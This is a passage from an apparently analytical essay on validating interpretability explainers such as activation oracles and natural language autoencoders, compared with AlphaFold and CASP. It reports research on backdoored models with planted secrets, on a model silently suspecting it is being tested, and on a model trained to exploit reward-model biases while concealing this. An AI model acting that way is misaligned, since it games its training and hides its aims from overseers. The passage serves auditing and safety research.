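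*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that reading activations can beat reading the conversation only when the activations contain something the conversation lacks, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning. A test on ordinary text mostly measures how well the explainer recovers the text.

### False answers and missing ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims in their explanations against the input text. For a passage about Korean history, one explanation mentioned a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. A substantial share of claims were false, and that share stayed roughly constant throughout training even as the reconstructions improved.

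Repeated sampling gives a rough measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among twenty answers worked best. When an auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, scoring each one worked better still. Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left answers for only 19% of the cases.

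Agreement between explanations cannot expose an error that the explainer makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle for the results of various sums, it kept answering 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar error in a test with secret words. For one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models that had a different secret word. Such an explainer would seem very accurate on the one model whose secret word was "book".

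Omissions are harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report a concept even though the activations contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the same could happen with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, because a model may be unable to describe its own trigger.

### Who explains the explainer?

An explainer with billions of weights is as opaque as the model it describes. If we can't trust a network until someone has explained it, the explainer seems to need its own explainer, and so on without end.

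Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which one can believe only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's past record. They want explanations whose content can be judged, and they call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. By this standard, the text from a natural language autoencoder is hardly an explanation, because it describes what the model represents at one point and gives no steps leading to the answer.

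But the regress stops if people can test an answer without trusting its source. People could compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured structures without understanding its weights. Similarly, they can test an explanation of a network by changing what it describes and checking whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly, as in the rabbit experiment. Huang and colleagues give another example. Llama 3.1 often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and their decoder's output referred to dates and times in about 30% of such cases. Other researchers had already found that suppressing units related to dates corrects the error.

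Sometimes evidence outside the network supports an explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker from early in the conversation. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

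This reply is convincing for specific claims, but some claims are much harder to test. When Llama 3.1 refuses a dangerous request, it usually cites the user's safety, but Huang and colleagues' decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A legal concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. However, that concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active almost anywhere.

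Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those the model never voiced it. Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers could only check that the rate of suspicion in the explanations moved in the expected direction, for example that it did not rise when they made the test questions more realistic. They also could not test anything an explainer left out, because an omission makes no claim.

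### The conditions behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold's developers had measured structures, families of related sequences, a precise target and blind tests. Networks have a partial substitute for each.

Compiled networks are the closest match to measured protein structures, because their makers know the whole mechanism. Thurnherr and Riesen provide 533,000 examples, about three times the number of entries in the Protein Data Bank in 2021. But the data bank is full of natural proteins, whereas these networks are tiny and look nothing like trained ones. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

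Models with planted secrets have the opposite problem. They are real language models, but their makers know only the secret, not how the weights store it or what else the model has learned. The collections are also small. One has 20 models with secret words, and another has 100 invented people. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations, so ordinary conversations made up 90% of the secret-word models' training data. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that the full training of a commercial model changes it in much richer ways.

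The nearest equivalent of a protein family is a population of networks trained separately on the same task. *Weight Oracles* cites work in which simple statistics of the weights predicted the performance of small networks almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98), but notes that nobody has verified that weights are as informative in large language models. Training hundreds of large models would be extremely expensive. Their units would also be in different orders, so their weights would not line up in columns as the sequences in a protein family do.

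Activations are a substitute that is easier to obtain, since one network can produce billions of them from ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders already learn from them without labels, much as a protein language model learns from sequences without structures. But activations lack the record of tolerated changes that a protein family provides. Researchers could create one by altering a network in many ways and rerunning it, which is far easier than making mutant proteins. Karvonen and colleagues mention one step in this direction, a model trained to explain the effects of swapping activations between runs.

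The fraction of variance explained is precise, but it does not measure truth, as the constant share of false claims shows. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) offers a better target, whether someone can rebuild the network from its explanation. The paper's networks have weights that were written directly instead of trained. Networks rebuilt from 200-word descriptions scored 100% on hidden test cases for algorithmic tasks and lost about 1.4 points on average on language tasks.

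On the algorithmic tasks, networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while control networks rebuilt without one had about 2,000 times as many. This test works for explanations in any format, so it doesn't require an agreed format for mechanisms. But the original networks came from code that people can describe, and a large trained network may have no accurate description as short as theirs.

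The closest thing to CASP's blind tests is an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

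Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent run the investigation with different sets of tools. With explanations from a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. When the agent could search the first stage of the training data, which contained the made-up documents, it did well with search alone, and the explanations added nothing.

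The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already held traces of the fictional study. This is acceptable for an auditor, since the copied knowledge came from the model being audited, but it weakens the evidence that the explanations came from the activations.

The audit was also less blind than CASP. It involved one model that researchers had already described in print, although the team chose an agent that had no knowledge of the paper. The same team built the explainer and revised the grading rules, which had given too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The revision may well have been fair, but in CASP independent assessors score the entries. In a closer equivalent, one group would plant secrets in new models each round and publish those secrets only after other groups had submitted their answers.
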